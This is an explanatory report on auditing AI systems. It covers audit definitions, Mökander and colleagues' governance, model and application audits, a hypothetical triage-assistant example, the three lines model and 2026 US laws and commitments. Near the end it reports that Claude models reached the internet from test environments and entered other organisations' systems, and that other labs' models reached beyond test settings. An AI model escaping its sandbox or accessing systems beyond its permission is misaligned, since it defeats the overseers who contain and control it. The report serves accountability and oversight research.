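# Auditing AI systems: layers of audit, certification and labels, and how the rules are enforced

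## What an AI audit is and what it is meant to achieve

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The system may be a chatbot, a social media feed, or software that ranks job applicants or scores criminal defendants. Companies order audits to find faults before their customers do. Researchers and journalists run them to expose harm, and lawmakers have begun to require them. The usual aim is accountability, which means that someone other than the engineers finds out how a system behaves and the people responsible for it answer for the result.

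An AI audit only produces information. A regulator, a court, a buyer or the company's own management then has to act on it. Diakopoulos argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026) that this information guarantees nothing until the people who receive it work to understand and apply it.

### The parts of an audit

Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the research group of Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested how accurately chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions about abortion law. The university group was the auditor, and the chatbots' developers were the auditees, meaning the companies or agencies whose systems an auditor examines. For criteria, the group compiled US states' abortion rules into a set of correct answers. Its evidence was thousands of chatbot responses to questions that real people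 might ask. It concluded that about 78% of responses were accurate on average, but that accuracy was lower in states with more restrictions, ranging from 99% in Vermont down to 44% in North Dakota. By the group's conservative estimate, more than 1.3 million people could be getting wrong information at any given time.

The remaining part of an audit is the people who receive the report. In this case, they were the audience at an academic conference, who can publicize a finding but cannot order anyone to fix the problem.

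Older industries define an audit precisely. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition, reproduced by the EU's railway agency, ERA, is a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging objectively how far the criteria are met. AI has no such settled definition. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as "any independent assessment of an identified audit target" that evaluates stated expectations, with accountability as an explicit or implied goal. Under this definition, auditors must be separate from the team that built the system, but they can work for the same company. The target must be concrete and ideally in real use, which excludes experiments on hypothetical models that the researchers trained themselves.

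In the book *Auditing AI* (2026), the Marquand House Collective, a group of eleven policymakers, lawyers, computer scientists and other scholars, defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" (as quoted by Diakopoulos) of the main claims made about an AI system, or of the expectations and standards that apply to it. This definition requires rigour, which Birhane and colleagues leave out, but it doesn't mention independence or purpose. A product team's careful test of its own model therefore meets the Collective's definition but not Birhane and colleagues', while a sloppy test by an outsider meets only the latter. The Collective treats independence as central to how far an audit can be trusted, rather than as part of the definition. Diakopoulos leans towards making it part of the definition, and would call the product team's test an "evaluation" or "assurance".

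A deeper disagreement is about whether an audit requires inside access. Metaxa told Penn Engineering that AI audits typically work from the outside, without the auditee's cooperation, whereas a company under financial audit has to hand over its data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term in its title for third-party work that rests on "deep, secure access to non-public information". *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam and colleagues, 2024) likewise requires formal access to the system, and by that definition the abortion study would not count as an audit. The broader usage seems more practical, provided that readers know which kind of audit produced a given conclusion. Outsiders can establish what a chatbot answers, but not what its developer knew or what the developer runs internally and has never released.

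### Benchmarks, red-teaming, impact assessments and inspections

A benchmark evaluation runs a system on a standard set of problems and reports a score. For example, a laboratory can test an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, to see how it compares with others. The score can serve as evidence in an audit once someone has specified what score a particular use requires and who must answer for a low one.

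In red-teaming, people attack a system to make it fail. Twitter did something close to this in 2021, after users noticed bias in the algorithm that cropped their pictures. It released the code at the DEF CON hacker convention and offered cash to participants who could demonstrate bias or potential harm, as Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini recount in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). Such a contest finds failures, but it doesn't measure how common they are or establish whether the system as a whole is acceptable.

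An impact assessment surveys the effects that a system or company has, or might have, on people. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* distinguishes it from an audit because organisations usually carry it out internally and it need not end in a determination such as pass or fail. The two overlap in practice. Birhane and colleagues' list of corporate audits includes a study of Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar, which the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility carried out for the company. Legislation also uses "audit" loosely, and the word may mean a self-assessment or a rigorous independent review, according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*.

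A government inspection draws on the legal powers of the state, and it can grow out of an audit. This happened with SABRE, the computerised reservation system that American Airlines built for travel agents. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from SABRE's search results and compiled data on the pattern. Penn Engineering describes this work as one of the earliest known AI audits. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, then the industry's regulator, opened an investigation in 1983. HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), a review of the Collective's book, reprints testimony in which American's president, Robert Crandall, told the Board that preferential display of the company's own flights was "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the system". The Board later banned "display bias", which the rival airlines had no power to do themselves.

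### Who performs the audit

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, an organisation checks itself. In 2018, for example, the press reported that Amazon had dropped an experimental hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. In a second-party audit, the auditor is a customer or another party with an interest in the organisation, such as a hospital that examines a supplier's diagnostic software before signing a contract. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an outside body with no stake in the result. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) include certification audits and audits required by statute in this category.

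AI researchers use the same words differently. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues call contractors second-party auditors and count auditors as third parties only if they have no contractual relationship with the auditee. Birhane and colleagues call every auditor under contract "internal", including the independent auditors that the EU's Digital Services Act requires for large online platforms. If the auditee pays a certification firm, ISO would therefore call the firm a third party, Costanza-Chock and colleagues would call it a second party, and Birhane and colleagues would call it internal.

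The label "audit" matters because companies use it in their advertising. Two academics working as contractors examined the code of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, and tested it on deliberately biased data. Other researchers then wrote an open letter objecting that pymetrics was marketing the study as a "third-party audit", since the company had funded the study and several pymetrics employees were co-authors.

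More independent auditors tend to have less access. Internal teams can see the code and are well placed to get faults fixed, but they seldom publish, so outsiders rarely learn whether anyone followed their advice. Auditors without a contract can publish what they like, but they struggle to get data, and companies may retaliate. These auditors have still produced some of the best-known findings. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores meant to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and showed that the scores wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

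### Checking against a rule, and looking for harm

A compliance audit takes its criteria from a law, a technical standard or the auditee's own policy. One such criterion in hiring is the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most selected group's rate. This kind of audit is attractive because two competent auditors who calculate and compare these rates should reach the same answer. However, a system can satisfy the rule and still do damage that the rule's drafters never considered.

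In other audits, the auditor first asks who might be harmed and how, and only then chooses a standard to measure against. HASTAC describes LYFT (Life Years from Transplant), a proposed statistical method for deciding who should be first in line for a kidney. Auditors measured how its results differed by age, gender, geography and race. No rule settled which differences were acceptable, so people had to argue about who deserves the chance to live longer. An auditee can reject such a standard far more easily than a legal threshold, as Crandall did when he accepted the facts about SABRE but denied that there was anything wrong with them.

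### From account books to algorithms

*Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, 2023) traces the long history of both styles. Modern financial auditing dates from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. From the 1980s, auditors also began to examine how firms manage their risks. Social scientists meanwhile developed audits to detect discrimination, with roots in the 1950s and 1960s. They sent out people or applications that differed in a single trait and compared the responses. In a well-known 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with similar fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more calls from employers than those with Black-sounding names. AI auditing has inherited motives from both traditions, since financial auditors largely sell reassurance and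 discrimination testers try to expose unfair treatment.

New York City's law on hiring software, passed in 2021 and put into effect in 2023, was the first to require audits of algorithms, according to Penn Engineering. California followed on September 9, 2026, with two laws that create a broader scheme. One sets criteria for designating independent organisations that can assess AI systems and models, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The registry must exist by January 1, 2029, and from that date unregistered persons may not conduct a "covered AI audit". Both laws define that term as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). California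 has thus chosen the accountant's model, and on that wording work like ProPublica's would fall outside the definition. OpenAI supported the two bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that they would add to a patchwork of rules while national and international standards were still developing.

### Six premises behind a legal requirement

Lawmakers who require audits want companies to behave differently as a result. For that to happen, six things have to be true:

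1. Auditors examine the systems that matter.
2. The audit measures what matters about those systems.
3. The auditor reports truthfully.
4. The report reaches someone with power over the auditee.
5. That person acts on it.
6. The action changes the auditee's conduct.

A chain of six premises like this is less reliable than it looks. If, for illustration, each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26%.

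Coverage can fail because the most worrying systems are never audited. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers may run dangerous systems only inside the company, where tests of public products cannot reach them. Where audits are voluntary, the least careful companies can opt out. Measurement can fail even when the auditor follows every rule. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined five audits of the DNA-matching software that US crime laboratories use. All five could pass as compliant with the relevant standard, but all fell short of the goals set by the standard's developers. Such an audit can do harm by lending credibility to a poor system, which critics call audit washing.

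Auditors are hardest to trust to report truthfully when the auditee selects, pays or employs them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) finds clear precedents for auditors compromised in each of these ways, and for auditees that used nondisclosure agreements to control which findings became public. An honest audit can therefore fail to reach anyone able to use it. HireVue, another company that screens job candidates, drew criticism for misrepresenting the results of an outside audit of its product and for requiring people to sign a nondisclosure agreement to read the report.

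An audit can lead to action more directly when the auditor is also a regulator. The UK Information Commissioner's Office investigated TikTok's use of children's data and imposed the fine itself, a case that *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites as an audit with real consequences. Sometimes the audited company acts on the findings. British and American government institutes tested AI models before release and found safety problems, which the developers fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues, who add that the mere prospect of outside review may lead companies to take precautions earlier. That is plausible, though the effect is presumably strongest on companies that expect a bad report to harm them.

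Most AI audits have not led to action. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms, consultancies and civil society groups, and found that only a subset led to the accountability the auditors wanted. The review probably misses some effects of academic work, which often appear years later and are hard to trace. The clearest results came from auditors who pressed for a specific remedy. Foxglove, a British non-profit law firm, helped to overturn an algorithm that had graded school exams and to stop the Home Office from using another to sort visa applications.

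Even a successful order may change only the conduct it covers. The Civil Aeronautics Board ended display bias in airline reservation systems, but Metaxa sees the same practice today in any online shop that sorts its results by "Top Recommended".

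## Auditing the company, the model and the application

An auditor can test a hiring algorithm on the task it was built for, but a large language model has no single task. One company trains it, and many others adapt it to write code, translate documents or answer customers. Neither the developer nor an auditor can list all these uses in advance.

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposed three layers of audit. A governance audit examines the company that develops the model, a model audit tests the model before its release, and an application audit checks a product built on the model.

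Mökander and colleagues based the scheme on 126 documents about existing audit procedures and more than 20 interviews with researchers, auditors, developers and policymakers. They did not test it by carrying out an audit.

### Why a general-purpose model needs more than one audit

Whether an answer does harm depends largely on where it appears. A phrase may be acceptable in one setting and offensive in another, and the legal meaning of discrimination differs between countries. An auditor who sees only the model cannot settle such questions, because nobody has yet decided where the model will be used.

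Auditing only the finished products would not be enough, because a product's maker usually cannot inspect or change the data on which another company trained the model. If 1,000 products shared one faulty model, 1,000 auditors would each have to find the fault, and only the model's developer could fix it at the source.

Mökander and colleagues make seven claims about how to audit such models:

1. Auditors must do more than check compliance, since no rulebook covers uses that nobody has thought of. They also have to search for risks.
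2. The auditors must come from outside, because a company under competitive pressure may ignore bad news from its own staff.
3. Developers must cooperate, because they control access to the model and have much of the expertise that auditors need.
4. Auditors must examine both the organisation and the technology.
5. Technical methods must change, since existing ones assume a system with one function, such as reading medical scans.
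6. Audits of the model itself are needed to identify its limits and tell product makers about them.
7. Some auditing must continue after release, because tests beforehand cannot reveal everything a system will do.

The third claim seems too strong, since Metaxa's study of chatbots and abortion law needed no help from the developers. Their cooperation matters more for evidence such as training data and internal risk reports.

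The three audits differ in timing, criteria, evidence and readership:

| | Governance audit | Model audit | Application audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The company that develops the model | The model after its initial training | A product built on the model |
| Timing | Before other companies adapt the model | Before release | Before launch, then continuously |
| Criteria | Sound risk management and complete records | Characteristics such as performance and robustness | Laws, sector standards, the model's intended uses and effects on people |
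| Evidence | Documents, staff, facilities and training data | The model and its training data | Inputs, outputs, user instructions and public claims |
| Output | A full report for management, with selected findings for regulators and product makers | A report on capabilities and limits | Published results, at least in summary, and logs of the product's behaviour |

Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits compulsory for every developer of large language models. They recommend using application audits more selectively, but do not say which products should have them.

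### Governance audits

A governance auditor reviews whether the company's risk management can catch the problems particular to language models. The company's own experts may be too attached to its methods to notice a serious flaw. The auditor also creates an audit trail, a dated record of the model's purpose, design, training data and tests. Part of this record can go into a model card, a short standard document that tells other companies what the model is for. Finally, the auditor establishes who in the company is responsible for what, so that someone has to answer for a failure.

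To show why organisation matters, Mökander and colleagues cite Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study of commercial software that classified faces by gender. The software was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and the companies quickly improved their products after the study came out. Mökander and colleagues conclude that the main problem was poor risk management rather than a limit of the technology. This is reasonable, since companies that could fix the fault so quickly could probably have found it earlier.

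Governance audits are best suited to risks that depend on the developer's own decisions, such as who gets access to a dangerous capability. They affect discrimination and false information only indirectly, because a company with excellent records can still produce a model that invents facts.

### Model audits

Model auditors can inspect something that does not depend on how the model is used, such as gaps in the training data, although this takes a lot of resources for very large datasets. They can also run the model on many different tasks and combine the scores, but the result then depends on how much weight each task gets. If a model scores 95% on translation and 60% on medical questions, its overall score is 77.5% with equal weights, but 91.5% if translation counts for nine-tenths of the total. A hospital would want to see the medical score separately.

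Mökander and colleagues advise auditors to choose characteristics that relate to a real social risk, carry over predictably into products, and are measurable with existing tools. They give four examples:

- **Performance** is how well the model does on a range of tasks. GLUE, a set of language tests, combines several tasks into one score, but models soon matched ordinary people on such tests, which made the scores less informative.
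- **Robustness** is how well the model copes with unusual or hostile inputs. AdvGLUE measures this with text that researchers have altered to mislead the model.
- **Information security** is how hard it is to extract the training data. Attackers have recovered names and social security numbers from language models. A metric called exposure estimates how far a model has memorised rare sequences.
- **Truthfulness** is how reliably the model separates fact from plausible falsehood. TruthfulQA tests it with 817 questions from 38 areas, including health and politics.

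Each score measures less than its name suggests. Mökander and colleagues warn, for example, that a model with a high TruthfulQA score may still be untruthful in a specialised field. They also leave most checks for discrimination to application audits, because a model auditor can find skewed training data but cannot tell whether a future product will discriminate unlawfully.

### Application audits

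An application audit has two parts. In one, the functionality audit, the auditor checks that the product's purpose is lawful and ethical, regardless of how well the model performs, and that this purpose fits the uses the developer intended for the model.

In the impact audit, the auditor looks only at the product's effects on people and the environment, not at its purpose or design. Before launch, auditors can test the product in a sandbox, an artificial setting that imitates the real one. After launch, they can review its outputs periodically or use a program that raises an alarm when outputs cross a set limit. If the effects are unacceptable, the company has to redesign the product or withdraw it.

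### How findings pass between the layers

Mökander and colleagues consider the three audits effective only in combination. In the governance audit, the developer must state which uses it permits and forbids. The model audit adds a list of the model's known weaknesses. An application auditor then uses both documents to check whether the product stays within the permitted uses and accounts for the weaknesses.

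Information also passes from the application audit back to the developer. The audit's logs show how the model fails in practice, and the developer can then retrain the model or correct the model card. At the next governance audit, the auditor checks whether the company has a working procedure for using this feedback.

The developer can help make the arrangement work by refusing access to product makers that will not accept an application audit. But it also has an incentive not to do this, because strict conditions may drive customers to a competitor. Vague documents are another problem, because the application auditor has nothing specific to check if a developer says only that its model "may make mistakes".

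### A worked example: the triage assistant

Suppose a vendor sells an assistant to hospital emergency departments. The assistant sends a nurse's notes on each new patient to a language model that another company developed. The model suggests how urgently the patient needs a doctor, and the nurse decides. This example and its numbers are invented.

To save money, the vendor set its software to pass only the last 300 words of each note to the model. Nurses list a patient's medicines at the top, so the model doesn't receive them when the note is long. One patient is an elderly man who has hit his head and seems well. He takes a blood thinner, which makes bleeding in the brain more likely, but the model rates him as a routine case.

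The governance auditor visits the developer and finds sound risk management. The developer permits medical use only if a clinician reviews every suggestion. The auditor records this condition but never sees the vendor's code.

The model auditor runs the model on thousands of complete medical notes. The model handles blood thinners correctly, but it rates the same symptoms as less urgent when the note is in Spanish. The auditor includes this weakness in the report.

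The application auditor then examines the assistant. Because of the earlier audits, the auditor knows to check that a nurse reviews every suggestion and that notes in Spanish bypass the model, and the vendor has arranged both. The auditor also tests the assistant on 500 sample notes before launch. It passes, but all the notes are short.

After launch, the auditor compares the assistant's suggestions for 10,000 patients with the judgement of senior nurses. The assistant underrated 284 patients, or 2.8%, which is within the 3% the hospital had agreed to tolerate. The auditor then separates the patients by the length of their notes and finds that the assistant underrated 2% of those with short notes (194 of 9,700) but 30% of those with long notes (90 of 300).

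Only the application audit could catch this fault, because the developer's model worked properly on the complete notes it received. Even then, the auditor had to look beyond the average to find it. Testing with longer sample notes would have exposed the problem before any patient was at risk.

The vendor repairs its software and sends the logs to the developer. The logs show that the model rates patients confidently even when the list of medicines is missing. The developer then adds a warning to the model card and trains the next version to point out missing information.

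Nobody in this example audited the vendor as an organisation. Such an audit might have revealed that one engineer shortened the notes without asking a clinician. Mökander and colleagues considered governance audits of product makers but rejected them as impractical, because the companies building on language models are numerous and scattered. That objection is weaker in medicine, where regulators already test and certify devices before sale.

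### Hard cases for the scheme

#### A model that changes every few weeks

If the developer updates the model behind the triage assistant every three weeks, an annual model audit covers one of about 17 versions produced that year. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that even major releases come about every 110 days. They judge that findings about a model go out of date fastest and findings about a company's governance slowest.

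This suggests a division of labour in which a governance auditor checks once a year that the developer repeats its safety tests before every update, and automated tools monitor the product between those checks. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, with additional reviews after major releases and serious incidents. They would also have an audit's conclusions expire after an important change, though they acknowledge that experts have not agreed on what counts as important. A product can change while its model stays the same, for instance when the vendor relaxes a filter or connects a new database.

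Repeating old tests may not be enough. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

#### An open-weight model that others alter

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and change it. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that people continually retrain such models and upload them again to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. This makes it unclear which version to audit, and when. Pinacho-Davidson (2026) writes in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* that Hugging Face has no effective control over what the models can do or how people use them.

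An audit of the original model provides little evidence about how the model behaves after someone removes its safeguards. The developer also loses its power over product makers, since it cannot take back published weights. The application auditor therefore has to do most of the work, testing the altered model from the beginning. The auditor can at least download that model without anyone's permission if whoever altered it has published it.

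#### An agent that uses outside tools

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and chooses tools, such as search engines or databases, as it goes. Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that an agent may build a different chain of tools for every request. An agent with ten tools can make three calls in 1,000 different sequences and five calls in 100,000, without counting the different inputs it might send to each tool.

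No auditor can test all of these. A model audit isn't enough either, because a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm when it works through a long series of tool calls, as Brundage and colleagues note. The application auditor can instead check which actions the agent has permission to take, whether it logs each one, and whether a separate program can stop the agent. These controls limit the damage an agent can do, but checking them doesn't establish that the agent will do its job well.

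#### A model that never leaves the company

A developer may use a powerful model for its own research and never release it. In the 2023 scheme, the model audit takes place before release, so this model would never get one. There may also be no outside product to audit, which would leave only the governance audit. Mökander and colleagues say that the governance audit should cover safeguards around high-risk projects that the company would rather not discuss publicly, but the governance auditor does not test what the model can do.

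The auditor also has to know that the model exists. Brundage and colleagues propose tracking how a company uses its computing power, so that a large secret training run would show up as computing power unaccounted for, though they concede that this is technically difficult. A simpler change to the scheme would be to require a model audit when a company starts using a powerful model internally, whether or not it plans to release it.

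On July 6, 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The requirement therefore applies to the company and does not depend on a model release.

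Developers must also publish a safety framework that covers their internal use of frontier models, MeriTalk reports. They must send the state regular summaries, every three months by default, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). An Illinois auditor can therefore ask about a model that the public has never seen. However, the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework rather than independently testing the model.

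### Limits and objections

#### The criteria are vague

Mökander and colleagues concede that nobody has fully satisfactory measures of qualities such as robustness and truthfulness. Different definitions of fairness can contradict each other, and companies may learn to score well on a popular test without improving anything else. They argue that imperfect working definitions are still useful, just as courts can settle disputes about truth even though philosophers disagree about what truth is.

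The Illinois law avoids some of this vagueness by using the company's own commitments as criteria. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says auditors will confirm that companies comply with "their own standards". Two auditors are more likely to agree on whether a company kept a written promise than on whether its model is safe. But a company that promises little will find it easier to pass.

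#### Nobody has to connect the layers

The scheme allows a different organisation to carry out each audit, since a specialist in corporate governance may know little about testing models. It doesn't make anyone responsible for passing the reports along. Mökander and colleagues say the auditors could be private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, non-profits or international organisations, but they don't choose among them. They acknowledge that an audit procedure is only as good as the institution backing it.

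Brundage and colleagues propose a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit, including subcontractors' work. This could work well within one developer. But the triage assistant involves a developer, a vendor and a hospital, and a lead auditor hired by the developer has no authority over the other two. The hospital could partly address this by requiring the vendor, in its purchasing contract, to obtain the model audit's findings and report failures to the developer.

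#### Faults can arise between components

Neumann and Singh object that model auditors tend to test components separately, while application auditors see the final result without learning what caused it. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another classifies the situation as a mental health crisis. The exchange ends with a formal report, although the employee had only mentioned a stressful moment.

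The triage assistant has the same problem. Mökander and colleagues say that application auditors can usually work with a product's inputs and outputs. Those were enough to discover that long notes led to bad ratings, but not to find the line of code that shortened the notes. Neumann and Singh want auditors to trace data as it moves between components and companies. This seems right for serious faults, although their paper sets out research directions rather than a procedure auditors could use today.

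#### Buyers cannot see the upper layers

Pinacho-Davidson adopts the three layers but argues that companies renting a model have little chance of inspecting its developer, so they should concentrate on the application. They would first test the model from outside with automated conversations, treating a harmful answer to an ordinary question as more serious than one that takes an elaborate trick. They would then assess the risk among the product's real users, under the company's own rules.

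This is sensible advice for a hospital, but it cannot replace the other layers, because conversation will not reliably reveal how a developer chose its training data. Pinacho-Davidson's argument also assumes that no law forces developers to accept thorough audits, and the Illinois requirement will weaken that assumption from 2028.

#### Three audits cost more than one

Mökander and colleagues say that they selected activities with a justifiable balance of costs and benefits, but they give no figures. Based on their own judgement rather than measurements, Gomez and colleagues rate model-level audits as expensive and disruptive, because these audits need scarce specialists and can delay a release. They rate governance audits as cheaper and less disruptive. They consider combining several levels the most expensive option overall, though auditors can save some work by sharing evidence.

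The best reply to the cost objection is to audit selectively. A hospital's triage assistant needs an application audit far more than a program that suggests titles for holiday photographs. The auditors of both products can use the same model report.

#### Some risks are beyond any audit

Mökander and colleagues give the example of translators and copywriters who lose work to a model that functions as intended. An auditor would find no fault to report, and the researchers recommend social and political reform instead. Deliberate misuse is also hard to eliminate, because an attacker needs only one weakness that the defenders missed.

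### Later versions and use in practice

*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) kept the three layers and extended the scheme to systems that produce images, sound and computer code. It dropped truthfulness from the examples of what a model auditor should test, presumably because truthfulness is hard to apply to a picture. It also expanded the section on information security to cover image generators, from which researchers had recovered training images.

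*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, a 2025 chapter in the *Research Handbook on the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, also adds the limitation that any fixed procedure may become obsolete as systems grow more autonomous and complex. It is more explicit about the difficulty of impact audits, noting that researchers have struggled to establish whether Facebook's recommendation algorithms cause political polarisation.

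Other researchers divide the work differently. Gomez and colleagues keep the governance and model levels in their proposal for audit departments inside AI companies, but their third level covers the systems around a model, such as access controls, monitoring and protection against theft. Brundage and colleagues, who cite the layered approach as a forerunner, want auditors to examine computing hardware as well. Both changes make sense for a developer whose greatest risks may come from stolen or unreleased models, but they are less useful to a hospital that has bought a product from someone else.

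Practice has developed more slowly. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, outside assessors of leading AI companies still concentrated on technical systems, often just the models, and paid much less attention to how the companies were run. Most assessments covered a single point in time.

In 2023, Mökander and colleagues complained that the proposed EU AI Act contained checks similar to application audits but nothing like governance or model audits. Governments have since pushed for more. Gomez and colleagues explain that the EU's later code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking how they manage systemic risks. The Illinois law also requires an outside auditor.

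On December 6, 2026, Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that leading AI companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. These commitments cover the developers and their models, so a product like the triage assistant would still need its own audit.

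## Internal controls, internal audit, outside auditors and the board

The word "layers" has a second meaning in discussions of AI auditing. In Mökander and colleagues' three layers, the auditor examines a company, a model or a product. Other writers use the word for a chain of people who check one another's work. An engineer tests a model, a risk manager reviews the tests, an internal auditor reviews the risk manager's work, and an outside auditor reviews the work of all three. All four may examine the same model, but they answer to different people and know different things.

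Six US companies promised in September 2026 to build such a chain. The idea comes from corporate risk management and is much older than the AI industry.

### The three lines model

The best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which originally called it the "three lines of defense". Compliance Week's *IIA's 'Three Lines of Defense' updated to stress collaboration* describes the first line as the managers who own a risk, the second as the staff who control risk and check compliance, and the third as the internal auditors who provide risk assurance. IIA (2020) dropped "of defense" from the name, arguing that companies take risks to seize opportunities as well as to protect themselves. The revised model also covers the board, which oversees all three lines, and outside auditors.

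*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) assigns the three lines to departments in a company that provides AI. The department that develops and runs the system is the first line, the risk management department is the second, and the internal audit department is the third.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into computers. First-line engineers set up a sealed network and let the model attack it. The second-line risk team bars test machines from connecting to the internet and inspects a sample each month. An internal auditor checks whether the team made those inspections, whether engineers could skip them when they were in a hurry, and whether anyone acted when a machine failed inspection.

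This example is invented, but Anthropic has reported four real cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Internal auditors must stay out of management for the model to work. Chartered IIA's *New lines* states that nobody can be independent of management and also take on management's duties. An auditor who wrote the rule about internet connections could not later check it independently, so the company would need someone else to do that. The auditor may still give advice. To protect this independence, internal auditors answer to the board rather than to the executives whose work they examine.

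Outside the company, there may also be an independent auditor and a regulator. Each participant has a different view and works under different pressure:

| | What they can see | Main pressure on them |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Their own system, in full detail | Launch dates, since reporting a fault delays their own work |
| Risk managers | Test results and incidents from many teams, largely as those teams describe them | Executives who want a release approved |
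| Internal auditors | Any record or employee, if the board backs them | An employer that controls their budget and careers |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows, often for a few weeks | A client that pays the fee and may not renew the contract |
| Board | Reports from everyone above | Investors, and reliance on executives for information |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand, plus public incidents | Politicians, lobbyists and a shortage of specialists |

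Internal audit is meant to combine an insider's access with some of an outsider's independence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) argues that the three lines model could help AI companies find and close gaps in their coverage of risks, and help boards oversee managers. A gap can arise, for example, when two teams each assume that the other has checked something. But the paper argues for these benefits without measuring them, and a company can fill every role in the model with people who have no real power. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* therefore expects the board's audit committee to examine whether the three lines work, with an outside auditor's help if needed.

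### A procedure for internal auditors, from 2020

The three lines model assigns roles but doesn't explain how an internal auditor should examine an algorithm. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed a procedure for this in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), borrowing methods from aerospace, medical devices and finance.

They imagined a consultancy with two clients. One wanted a tool to screen for child abuse, and the other was a photo booth company that wanted a camera to take the picture when customers smiled. The booth shows how the five stages work:

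1. **Scoping.** The auditors review the product's purpose and possible harms, and compare them with the company's declared principles. They might ask which customers the camera could fail to photograph.
2. **Mapping.** They establish who built each part and who makes the decisions, and they interview those people. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists how each part could fail and how serious the result would be.
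3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the project's documents, including the model card and a datasheet on the origin and contents of the training data. If nobody recorded whose faces are in the data, the auditors have already found a problem.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, for example with older faces or poor lighting, and rank the resulting risks by likelihood and severity.
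5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles from the first stage, agree on a plan for repairs and write a summary report. The company keeps the records in a design history file, as makers of medical devices do.

The whole procedure takes place before launch, when the company can still abandon the product. Outside auditors often arrive only after the public has started using it.

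Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine. Internal critics can also have little job security. Two of the framework's co-authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led Google's ethical AI team. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, while Gebru said she had been fired. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, alleging that she had breached its code of conduct. The three lines model is supposed to protect internal auditors by having them report to the board, but neither Gebru nor Mitchell held such a post.

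Companies have since adopted the documents more readily than the procedure. Model cards, which Mitchell, Gebru and others had proposed a little earlier, now accompany many major releases, often as much longer "system cards". Internal auditors with access to every project are rarer, and Gomez and colleagues were still arguing for internal audit at frontier AI companies in 2025. This is unsurprising, since a model card takes some staff time, while an internal auditor may delay a profitable launch.

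### The White House accord of September 29, 2026

On September 29, 2026, US President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Trump published the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

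The accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached beyond test environments. Each company committed itself to "four layers of controls and audits":

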